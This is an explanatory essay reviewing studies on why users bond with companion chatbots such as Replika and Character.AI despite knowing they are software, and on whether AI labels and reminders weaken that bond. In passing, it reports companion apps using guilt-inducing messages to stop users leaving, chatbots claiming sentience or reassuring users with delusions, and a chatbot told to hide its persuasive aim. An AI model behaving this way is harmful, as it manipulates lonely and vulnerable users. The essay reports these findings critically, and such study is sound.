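# Why knowing it is an AI does not prevent attachment to companion chatbots

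## What users of companion chatbots know, and how attached they become

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people build or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best known are Replika and Character.AI. Replika launched in 2017 and offers each user a partner with a chosen name, an avatar and a memory of earlier conversations. It had over 30 million users by August 2024 (Manoli, Pauketat et al., 2026, *Digital Companionship*). Character.AI dates from 2021 and lets users write characters, many of them borrowed from films, games or bands, and publish them for other people to talk to. By 2025 it had 18 million characters and more than 20 million users (Ma, Niu et al., 2026, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*).

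The company behind Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced the result of an auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026; Dent, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, Engadget, 3 December 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has yet to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to close the sale around the end of the month. Under the plan, the chatbots keep running and adult users keep their characters and chat histories.

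Strong reactions to chatbots are much older than either product. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he attributed such reactions to "powerful delusional thinking". That description doesn't quite fit the secretary, who, as Weizenbaum noted, surely knew that she was typing to a program. Hers is the first recorded case of someone treating a conversation as private while knowing it was with a machine.

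Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a companion, turns to it for comfort and suffers on losing it. Wanting privacy falls short of this. The definition describes only the attached person, so it can apply to a bond with a chatbot whether or not the chatbot has any inner life. Emotional dependence is a stronger condition, in which the person struggles to cope without the chatbot. Many attached users are not dependent, though published figures sometimes do not distinguish between the two.

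"Knowing it is an AI" can mean at least three things. The first is believing that the companion is software and that no human is typing the replies. The second is believing that the software has no feelings. This belief is more contestable, and someone can understand that Replika is a program and still think it loves them back. The third is keeping both beliefs in mind during a conversation, which a user who holds them may not do. An AI label supplies only the first belief, which most of the adults researchers have studied already hold.

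### People who know and bond anyway

The most detailed study of what heavy users believe is by Manoli and colleagues, who surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 users of ChatGPT, then interviewed 15 from each group for 45 to 90 minutes. Participants had to have used the chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. The Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot than the ChatGPT users (an average rating of 6.61 against 2.44), and more of the kind of trust that lets a person admit their worst mistakes. But they did not think it was more competent, and the two groups barely differed in how much they trusted the chatbot's performance.

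The survey also asked whether any existing AI is sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users said yes, so it would be too strong to say that users in general "know" AI is not sentient. The remaining 72% of Replika users thought that AI would become sentient later or never would. When asked about their own chatbot, Replika users rated its sentience at 5.43 on average and ChatGPT users at 2.14, so some people may believe that AI in general has no experiences but that their own chatbot has some. The paper's main results do not include the most relevant comparison, between the love reported by users who believe AI is sentient and the love reported by those who don't.

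About half of the Replika users interviewed credited their companion with genuine human qualities. The rest were attached to their companion but did not go that far. Manoli and colleagues call this pattern "bounded personhood", in which a user forms a deep emotional bond with a chatbot without granting it the status of a real person. One 52-year-old man, who lived alone after a divorce, described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He also called this a "make-believe" world and said he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and emotions.

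Similar cases occurred with ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets mainly for practical tasks. A 23-year-old engineering student had begun confiding in it after a move to a new city left him isolated. He doubted that it was alive, but he told the interviewer he would hesitate to delete the app because it felt like a person and removing it would feel like "killing it".

Most interviewees explained the contradiction by saying that the conversation felt real and natural while it lasted, but when they stopped to consider what the AI was, they concluded that it could not be real. Some researchers call this combination dual consciousness. The interviews are decent evidence that a person can hold a belief without having it in mind, although the evidence is weaker because these users were recalling their conversations for an interviewer some time afterwards.

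People may also tell an interviewer what they think a researcher wants to hear. Posts that users write for one another are less exposed to that problem. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of the same name, which has more than 27,000 members. More posts described a relationship that began unplanned, often during a work task, than a deliberate search for a partner (10.2% against 6.5%). Some members expressed love for a companion while acknowledging what it was. "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him," one wrote. Another regularly questioned a companion named Wren about the code and probabilities behind his answers, and reported that hearing about the mechanics was part of the reason for falling in love. "The transparency keeps me grounded," this member wrote, adding that it had made the feelings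 stronger. This is only one person's account, but it runs against the expectation that learning how a chatbot works will end the attachment.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also graded the posts for anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Only 1.3% of posts treated the AI as fully human. Another 42.2% showed moderate to high anthropomorphism with "strong suspension of disbelief", a term in the grading scheme that implies the users knew the AI was not human. Only 1.9% maintained a clear distinction between the AI and a person.

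These percentages are rough, because a language model assigned the grades and a second model that repeated the grading agreed with it only moderately. The community's rules also distort them. Moderators forbid discussion of whether AI is sentient because they say it derails conversation, so members who believe their partner has feelings have a reason not to say so.

Character.AI's users show much the same mixture in a setting closer to role-play. Ma and colleagues collected 22,374 posts from the service's Reddit community, dating from October 2022 to March 2025, and used a language model to sort them by theme. The model classified 4,432 posts (19.81%) as showing emotional attachment. That figure probably overstates how many posts came from attached users, and it does not measure attachment in the sense used above. The category's definition refers to emotional dependency, and its examples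 range from gratitude to failing at school. In a test set of 400 posts, the model labeled 74 as describing some emotional outcome, while human coders labeled 33. The true share of posts about attachment may be well under a fifth, and it would not show what share of users are attached.

In one post, a user was upset by a character's declarations of love because they knew the love was not real but wished it were. Another user had created a character modeled on a girlfriend who had died. This user knew the character was not her and felt foolish for creating it, but took comfort in being able to pretend.

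How Character.AI users treat their companions is better evidence of what they believe than what they say they know. They delete replies, edit them, and swipe for new ones until they get one they like. One user wrote a summary of the plot every four messages because the character kept forgetting it. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 50-year-old woman whose Replika told her, during a conversation about unconditional love, that he wanted a week or two away from her. She was "heartbroken" and pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from his memory. Erasing it shows that she knew her partner was software, but this knowledge did not prevent her heartbreak.

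Data & Society, a research institute, found similar results in more than a year of interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support, and with therapists, clinicians and developers. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026), the institute's policy manager, writes that participants overall "were not confused about the nature of chatbots" and still found comfort and relief in them. Oduro does not say how many users took part. The finding also concerns comfort more than lasting bonds, so it is better evidence that users know they are talking to an AI than that they become attached to it.

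Technical expertise does not seem to prevent attachment. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built a personal agent named Liv on Anthropic's model Claude, gave it a phone number and a sense of humour based on his own, and added it to group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) includes his account: "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." This is one man studying himself, and the feeling of company he describes may not amount to attachment. But he knew Liv was an AI because he had built it, and he says he kept reminding himself that it was a tool.

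### Grief over lost companions

Distress at losing a companion is part of what attachment means, and it is harder to dismiss than a survey answer such as "I love it". Companies have several times altered or withdrawn companions to which large numbers of people had become attached, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews what happened. In February 2023 Replika removed its erotic role-play features, and users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Some months later another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, and its users organised digital funerals. A study by Banks, cited in the review, found that Soulmate users wavered between seeing the loss as a piece of technology becoming obsolete, the end of a relationship, and a death.

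Users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025. So many complained that the company restored it for a time. Posts about model updates and loss made up 16.73% of those that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed from the My Boyfriend is AI community. One member wrote that they had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. These are still self-reports, but they describe actions, such as holding funerals and working extra shifts, that take more effort than answering a rating scale.

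The mourners' complaints also show that they know their companions are software. Members of this community respond to updates by comparing version numbers, keeping backups, and writing instructions meant to restore the old personality under the new model. One member, whose AI husband of ten months had suddenly turned down an expression of love, blamed the company for changing GPT-4o and could not stop crying. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married user who had uninstalled a role-play companion to stop neglecting a spouse and children. The user wrote, "I know she was just lines of code," but also said that the emotions had been real and described feeling broken by the loss.

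Belief may still matter to the strength of the bond. In posts from five Reddit communities about companions, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that strong anthropomorphism went together with intense grief. Crediting a companion with an inner life may deepen the attachment, or a deep attachment may lead people to credit the companion with an inner life. Posts collected after the event are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

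### Who is missing from the evidence

These studies show that knowing a chatbot is an AI does not always prevent attachment. They do not show how often it does prevent attachment, because the researchers recruited or observed people who had kept using companion chatbots. Someone who tried Replika for a weekend, kept remembering that it was a program and deleted it would not meet the three hours of use a week that Manoli and colleagues required, and would have little reason to join a forum about AI boyfriends.

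For some users, knowing that the companion is an AI does weaken the bond or keep it from forming. Many of the ChatGPT users in the interviews resisted emotional engagement, some because they doubted that an AI could return their feelings and others because they feared becoming dependent. A member of the My Boyfriend is AI community said that whenever the text broke, they were reminded that the companion had no real feelings, and "everything felt cheap". A study that followed new users from their first conversation, including those who quit, could measure how common this is.

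The evidence on whether users keep in mind that the chatbot is an AI while they chat is even weaker. Surveys, interviews and forum posts record what people think when they are not chatting. None of these researchers asked users what they believed during a conversation, which is when interviewees say the knowledge fades.

Some people may not even know that the companion is software, most obviously young children and people with delusions, but the studies contain little evidence on either group. The My Boyfriend is AI community admits only adults, and the youngest person Manoli and colleagues interviewed was 22. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports figures from state attorneys general who oppose the sale of Character.AI's data. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million and say that 2.1 million, about a tenth, belong to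 minors. That count does not measure what the account holders believe, and it 
includes minors of different ages, though a sixteen-year-old is in a very different position from a six-year-old.

The closest figure for delusions is the 4.6% of posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed as "reality dissociation" or confusion. That category includes people who build elaborate fantasy scenarios, which a person can do without being mistaken about anything. Replika users who think AI is already sentient don't count as deluded in this sense either, because their belief is about what software can feel, and telling them that their companion is software would not contradict it. A man active in the Replika community, interviewed by Manoli and colleagues, had seen a few cases online that are closer to the real problem, in which a chatbot reassured people with apparent psychotic tendencies about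 their beliefs. Telling someone in that state that their partner is an AI might give them new information, or they might fit it into the delusion.

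## How attachment forms without a false belief

Suppose a woman named Ruth has missed a promotion and hasn't told her husband. At eleven at night she types the news to a companion chatbot. She named it Sam and chose its face, and she knows it is software. Sam replies that this must sting, especially after she spent the spring covering for the colleague who got the job, a detail Ruth had mentioned a week earlier. Ruth finally feels understood. She admits, without having planned to, that part of her is relieved because she never wanted to manage people. She opens the app again the next night.

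Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's intimacy process model (1988) describes how people become close in relationships such as friendships and marriages. One person reveals something private, the other responds, and the first feels closer if the response leaves them feeling understood, validated and cared for, which psychologists call perceived responsiveness. In this model, closeness depends on how the response comes across to the person who confided, with no separate requirement that the listener be human. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply the model to chatbots and conclude that it fits at least some users, who confide in the chatbot and find its replies responsive.

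### Where the belief might matter

Ruth can confide in Sam without thinking that Sam is a person, just as people confide in diaries. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a secret to either a human or a chatbot, and coders rated the two sets of confessions equally intimate. Sam's reply depends on what Ruth typed and what the software had stored about her spring, not on whether she believes Sam is a person.

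Feeling heard is the harder step to explain. Ruth can feel understood without any illusion, because she can check Sam's reply against her own situation and see that it fits. Feeling cared for seems to require someone who cares, but when participants in another experiment talked about their feelings, their mood improved equally and they felt equally good about the relationship whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a human.

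After that, people find it easy to confide more, and a chatbot can encourage them by appearing to confide in return. In a three-week study that varied how much a chatbot said about itself, hearing more from the chatbot led participants to reveal more about themselves and feel closer to it.

Ruth only has to remember that it helped, and she may come back the next night. But many people lose interest at this stage. In one two-week study, new Replika users spent 20 minutes on the app on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day onward, and Smith and colleagues cite two longer studies with a similar decline. The participants had little experience of chatbots and may not have needed what a companion offers.

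Ruth doesn't need to believe at any step that Sam is a person, though the belief might still strengthen her attachment. In one experiment, people spent 20 minutes with a human face to face, with a human online, or with Replika. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants liked the human partners more and thought them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that people enjoy being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise. Sam can't turn Ruth away, and if she knows that, his warmth may mean less to her.

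### Knowing and feeling at once

Ruth knows that Sam cannot care about her, but she feels connected to him anyway. Smith and colleagues call this state of mind dual consciousness, a term they take from earlier research. They quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was an AI in an app and wrote that "she does genuinely make me happy".

Smith and colleagues use a two-stage account from Machia, Corral and Jakubiak to explain how attachment can last even though the user knows the chatbot is an AI. The user first processes the conversation automatically, and it feels human. The user may then reflect on what is producing the words, which can weaken the connection. According to this account, lonely people tend to skip the reflection. That would explain why so many of the users Manoli and colleagues interviewed saw the contradiction only when they stopped to think. The account is still a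 proposal about mental processes, and the studies that support it mostly measure how people feel afterwards.

Some kinds of knowledge seem to disturb attachment more than others. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion the researchers had built. In interviews afterward, they showed participants the hidden goals and strategies Day had followed in each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, while others felt disenchanted. The disenchanted participants had known from the start that Day was an AI, so their disappointment came from learning how it had steered them.

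### Testing whether feeling heard matters

The best experiments on the "feeling heard" step measured loneliness, which is easier to change in a short session than attachment. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the same chatbot but was told it was human. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person. YouTube had no significant effect, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

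The group that believed the chatbot was human improved by 9.9 points, but this figure is hard to interpret. Only 37% of the people told that the chatbot was human believed it, and the researchers dropped the rest, which left 32. Those 32 had also started out lonelier (42.7 against 33.5 for the people who knew), so their scores had more room to drop, and they may have differed in other ways. The experiment shows that the relief doesn't depend on a false belief, but leaves open whether a false belief would add to it.

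A second experiment extended the conversations to a week. Loneliness dropped after every daily session, with the sharpest drop on the first day. But the benefit did not build up, since loneliness also drifted down over the week in a control group that only answered the survey. One participant enjoyed having "someone (or something...I guess?)" to listen, an example of dual consciousness.

To find out why the chatbot helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three versions built on the same model. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant reduced it by 2.1, while a bot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar did not reduce it. On a 100-point scale, people rated feeling heard at 71 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited bot. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice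 as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as its conversational skill did.

This is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one, because participants were randomly assigned to each version. The evidence that it does so by making people feel heard is weaker. The researchers measured that feeling after the conversation and did not vary it separately, so people who felt less lonely may simply have rated the chatbot more generously. The versions also differed in more than warmth. The companion was called Jessie, while the other two were called "AI assistant" and seem to have labeled every message as AI-generated.

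*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the published version of this research, rules out confiding alone and distraction alone as explanations for the effect. Part of the effect comes from the chatbot's reply, as the intimacy process model would predict. But 15 minutes of relief in a paid participant falls far short of attachment. These experiments test a step toward it, using models much less advanced than today's.

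### Social cues

Researchers offer three main explanations for why users stay attached to a chatbot they know is an AI. All three may apply to the same user, but they lead to different expectations about what an AI label can do.

The oldest explanation, known by the slogan "computers are social actors", comes from experiments in the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues. They found that people are polite to machines and respond differently to male and female computer voices. On this view, cues such as language and turn-taking trigger social habits, whatever the person believes about the machine.

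People need very few cues to see something as an agent. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes. All but one of the viewers described the shapes as creatures that fought, chased or tried to escape. Reinecke argues that language is an especially strong cue, since even infants who can't yet talk treat communication as a sign of an agent.

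If human-like cues cause attachment, an AI label should change little, because the chatbot still talks like a person. Changing those cues should have more effect. Reinecke's example of such a cue is whether a chatbot refers to itself as "I".

Critics dispute that people do this mindlessly. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* covers a study of people in romantic relationships with Replika, who understood that their partner was an AI and responded to it socially on purpose. Many preferred it to human company. Cues also don't account for the differences between users, since everyone who opens Replika meets roughly the same ones, yet some people fall in love and others are bored within days. Cues alone can't explain why Ruth would grieve for Sam, even if they can explain why she says good night to him.

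### The appeal of something that isn't human

Users may also like companions because they are machines. Lopez Torres (2023), in *Before and After Lockdown*, interviewed 20 Replika users twice over about a year. Many thought their companions more trustworthy than people because they weren't human. A few welcomed the software's poor memory, since it would forget a confession in five minutes and so couldn't cause awkwardness later. When ChatGPT appeared, its fluency put some interviewees off because they could no longer tell its speech from a human's.

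Constant availability also encourages attachment. Ruth's friends wouldn't be glad to hear about the promotion at eleven every night for a month, but a chatbot can respond every time. Linnea Laestadius, who studied nearly 600 Reddit posts by Replika users, told Scientific American that people can have their feelings validated 24 hours a day, and that this carries "an incredible risk of dependency".

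For a user like this, an AI label confirms what makes the companion attractive. It might even strengthen the bond, which is why some researchers expect reminders to make people confide more. Other information could weaken the bond. Ruth feels safe because Sam won't judge her or gossip, and she might feel less safe if she were notified that the company's staff can read her messages.

This explanation accounts better for why people confide in chatbots than for why they love them. Some people in the same interviews wanted their companions to be more than discreet machines. One user dressed his companion in a hoodie and jeans to take her camping, so that she wouldn't be cold, and said this made the role-play feel more real.

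### Half-believing in a mind

Users may also keep some belief that there is a mind behind the words. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, tested the company's language model LaMDA as part of his job and became convinced that it was sentient. In one study that Reinecke cites, 67% of participants attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. In another, reading transcripts made people more inclined to see human qualities in ChatGPT, even though the researchers had explained that a language model wrote them.

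Chatbots can reinforce such beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had fallen into delusions while using chatbots. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how common the pattern is among people like Ruth, but they do show chatbots contradicting what users may have read on a label.

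If a partial belief that the AI has feelings sustains the bond, labeling the chatbot as an AI does not address that belief. A statement that it has no feelings would, but users might not accept it from the company that also advertises Replika as a companion "who cares."

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) examined how beliefs about a chatbot's mind affect people over time. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. Participants repeatedly answered survey questions, including whether Replika could feel pain or love and whether it was conscious. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported more desire for company than the word-game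 group on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

Within the Replika group, people who wanted someone to talk to more on day 1 went on to anthropomorphise Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported a larger effect on their interactions with family and friends (0.52), usually a helpful one. Guingrich and Graziano ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and reporting social effects.

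The random assignment supports only the comparison between Replika and the word games. The study did not randomise how much participants anthropomorphised, so the mediation result is correlational. Finding the chats helpful might have led some participants to credit Replika with more of a mind. The "social effects" are also participants' own impressions, and their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no link with anthropomorphism. Some players also attributed mental qualities to the word games, which suggests that a high score on these questions can reflect something looser than a considered belief.

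Three weeks of daily conversation evidently doesn't make most people attached to a chatbot. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. A five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano review, is more relevant to how attachment forms. The 89 participants were encouraged to talk to ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini about personal matters. Their attachment rose but their dependence did not, and those who saw the AI as more humanlike tended to be more attached. They had not been looking for a companion, so the trial is some evidence that attachment can begin in people who never sought it.

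### Characters, celebrities and a partner that answers

Knowing what something is does not always stop people from responding to it emotionally, and this is not unique to chatbots. PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* compares attachment to a chatbot with crying at a film whose characters we know are not real. We would not expect an on-screen label reading "this is fiction" to stop the tears. Psychologists call one-sided bonds of this sort, whether with characters or celebrities, parasocial, and some people grieve when a series ends or a singer dies.

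The comparison with film characters fails on responsiveness, which is central to the intimacy process model. A viewer can feel strongly about a character and even tell the character about a lost promotion, but won't feel heard, because the character can't reply or bring up other events in the viewer's life. A companion chatbot can do both. It can also tell a user that it missed her, which is a claim about their relationship that a film character never makes to a viewer.

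*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) includes a table comparing things people become attached to. Celebrities have inner lives, but they don't respond to a fan, comfort her or come when she wants them. Objects are available but do nothing else. AI companions have every feature in the table at least to some degree, including apparent empathy and the absence of judgement, while other people usually aren't constantly available. The classification is De Freitas's own, and "sentient" in the table means only that users perceive an inner life.

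### The four markers of attachment, and the pull of caregiving

De Freitas uses the comparison to argue that these bonds are attachment in the full psychological sense. Attachment theory began with infants and their caregivers. It has four markers of attachment: closeness, distress at loss, turning to the other for comfort (a "safe haven"), and drawing enough confidence from the bond to go out and do things (a "secure base").

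In one survey, Replika users rated their Replika as closer to them than everyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. In separate interviews, Replika users described keeping the app open while they worked, though that could be habit, as with any app. On separation, De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and less only than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, so the reaction they expected seems closer to grief than to a customer's annoyance.

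Much of the evidence that companion chatbots can serve as a safe haven comes from the loneliness experiments. In one study, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The secure base has the least support, as De Freitas acknowledges. In a six-week trial, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university, but this doesn't establish that the companion gave them the confidence to explore.

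De Freitas adds that companions draw on a second system, the one that moves people to care for someone in distress. An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment on the general public, such tactics kept people in the conversation longer. If Sam told Ruth that he would be lonely without her, leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and walking away from someone who seemed to need her.

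She could know that Sam isn't lonely and still feel unkind. The engineering student who told Manoli and colleagues that deleting ChatGPT would feel like killing it was in a similar position. But people may also keep talking after a message like Sam's out of curiosity or irritation, so the longer conversations don't prove that they felt guilty. De Freitas proposes testing whether the same message keeps strongly attached users talking longer than new ones, as it should if caregiving is the cause. De Freitas also recommends that designers keep the features that comfort people, such as steady availability, and remove the simulated distress at goodbye.

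## What AI labels and reminders change

Suppose the app starts interrupting Ruth every three hours with a notice that Sam is an AI and can't feel human emotion. Some US states now require such reminders, which, unlike a one-time AI label, repeat during use. Lawmakers hope the reminders will keep people from becoming too attached. For that to work, Ruth has to notice the message, be reminded by it that Sam is an AI, see him as less human, become less attached as a result, and be better off for it. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly on people who had no companion chatbot.

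### Changing only the supposed author

The best evidence that knowing a reply came from an AI matters comes from experiments that separate what the reply contains from who people think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate, so the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

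Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In one study, each participant described a recent emotional experience and read a reply written by an AI. Those who believed another participant had written the reply found it more empathic than those who believed an AI had.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, puts the original difference at 0.34 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

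The AI label lowered ratings most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care. In the replication, it had no significant effect on how well people thought they were understood. That makes sense in Ruth's case, since she can check whether Sam understands her but can judge whether he cares only by what she believes about him.

Closeness is more like attachment than empathy is, and Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. German students spent 15 minutes answering questions with a partner, such as what their most treasured memory was, and reading each other's answers. They then rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine drawings of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness. Some students believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was human.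 In each group, about half actually received answers from an AI.

Believing that their partner was an AI made students feel less close to it, but they still grew closer during the conversation. Students who believed they had an AI partner finished with an average closeness of 3.72, against 4.17 for those who believed they had a human one, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness rose by 1.03 points in the first group and 1.21 in the second.

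These numbers have limitations. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, so no partner responded to what a student wrote, which is a large part of what a companion does. They also excluded people with mental health difficulties, who are among the users that reminders are meant to protect.

### Telling people what they already know

These experiments compare people who think their partner is human with people who think it is an AI. Losing the belief that a partner is human seems to reduce closeness somewhat, but Ruth never held that belief, because she has known that Sam is software since she picked his face.

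Ruth also differs from the participants because she chose Sam. Rubin and colleagues found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently preferred a human to an AI. Companion users chose an AI, and those who found its sympathy hollow have probably left. After a few months, Ruth has her own experience of whether talking to Sam helps, and she weighs any notice against it. She also sees the same notice repeatedly, and by the fiftieth time she may dismiss it without reading it.

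A fairer test of a label for someone like Ruth compares it with no label, as two experiments from 2026 do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterward, 97.8% of this group remembered the label, so people do notice a prominent one. But it added little to what they knew, because at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI whether or not they saw a label. Of those who saw none, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

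The label made no meaningful difference to how much the chatbot changed people's minds or how warmly they felt toward it. The experiment could rule out an effect on warmth larger than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, but not a smaller one.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied conversations closer to those people have with companion chatbots in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a constant banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust, willingness to come back and perceived responsiveness.

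Telling people something they didn't already know worked better. Other participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less and were less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and were just as sure they had been in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while its influence works through feelings that the warnings don't change.

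Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a stronger result by showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose. This roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect and made people rate it about five points colder. The participants who became disenchanted with Day after Yun and colleagues revealed its strategies may have reacted similarly. Showing Ruth how the company has instructed Sam to keep her talking seems more likely to cool her feelings than showing her the word "AI".

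Still, neither experiment tested a reminder that stops the conversation, which might prompt thoughts that an easily ignored banner doesn't. Both experiments also lasted a single session and recruited from the general public, so they can't show what happens to an existing bond.

### From remembering to feeling less attached

Users say they tend to stop reflecting during a conversation, and a well-timed reminder might prompt them to start again. It is uncertain whether they would then anthropomorphise the companion less, because its next message would come with the same name, face and memories. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats disclosure as a basic safeguard that may not be enough alone, and advises designers to consider names, backstories and emotional language as well.

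The chatbot can also contradict the notice. CSBA's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors* reports that AI companions tested by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions despite the disclaimers. A user who sees a disclaimer once an hour may read many declarations of love in between.

Even if reminders did reduce anthropomorphism, they might not weaken attachment, because the attachment may have come first, as with the grieving users on Reddit. To test this, researchers would have to change how human a companion seems to people who are already attached and see whether their attachment weakens.

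Companies have sometimes ended these relationships by accident when they changed how a chatbot behaves. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. The user had known all along that it wasn't human and kept talking to it anyway. After an update made it cooler and more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved and stopped using it altogether.

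### Could reminders make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius, who studied the Replika posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, think that reminders might do harm. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* makes this argument but reports no trial. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments, and that people who feel connected to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human.

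One concern in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* is that reminders will reassure people that the listener is only a machine, leading them to confide more and so become more attached.

The label experiments offer little support for the idea that reminding people they are talking to an AI makes them confide more. Kleinert and colleagues scored students' answers for words about themselves, their emotions and other people. The scores were almost identical whether students thought they were writing to an AI or to a human (34.14 and 34.05), and students wrote shorter answers when they thought the reader was an AI. These results don't refute the idea, because students answering set questions may have had less to hide than Ruth does. But if a reminder can't weaken Ruth's bond with Sam because she already knows so well that Sam is an AI,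 it is hard to see why the same reminder would make her confide more.

Sadness seems a more likely result, since the reminder only has to bring up something the user prefers not to think about. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to research on a "bittersweet paradox of emotional connection with AI", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad because it isn't human. Being told that their one source of support isn't a person could make an already isolated user feel more alone. The experiments by Rubin and colleagues are at least consistent with this, because people felt worse after reading a reply if they thought an AI had written it.

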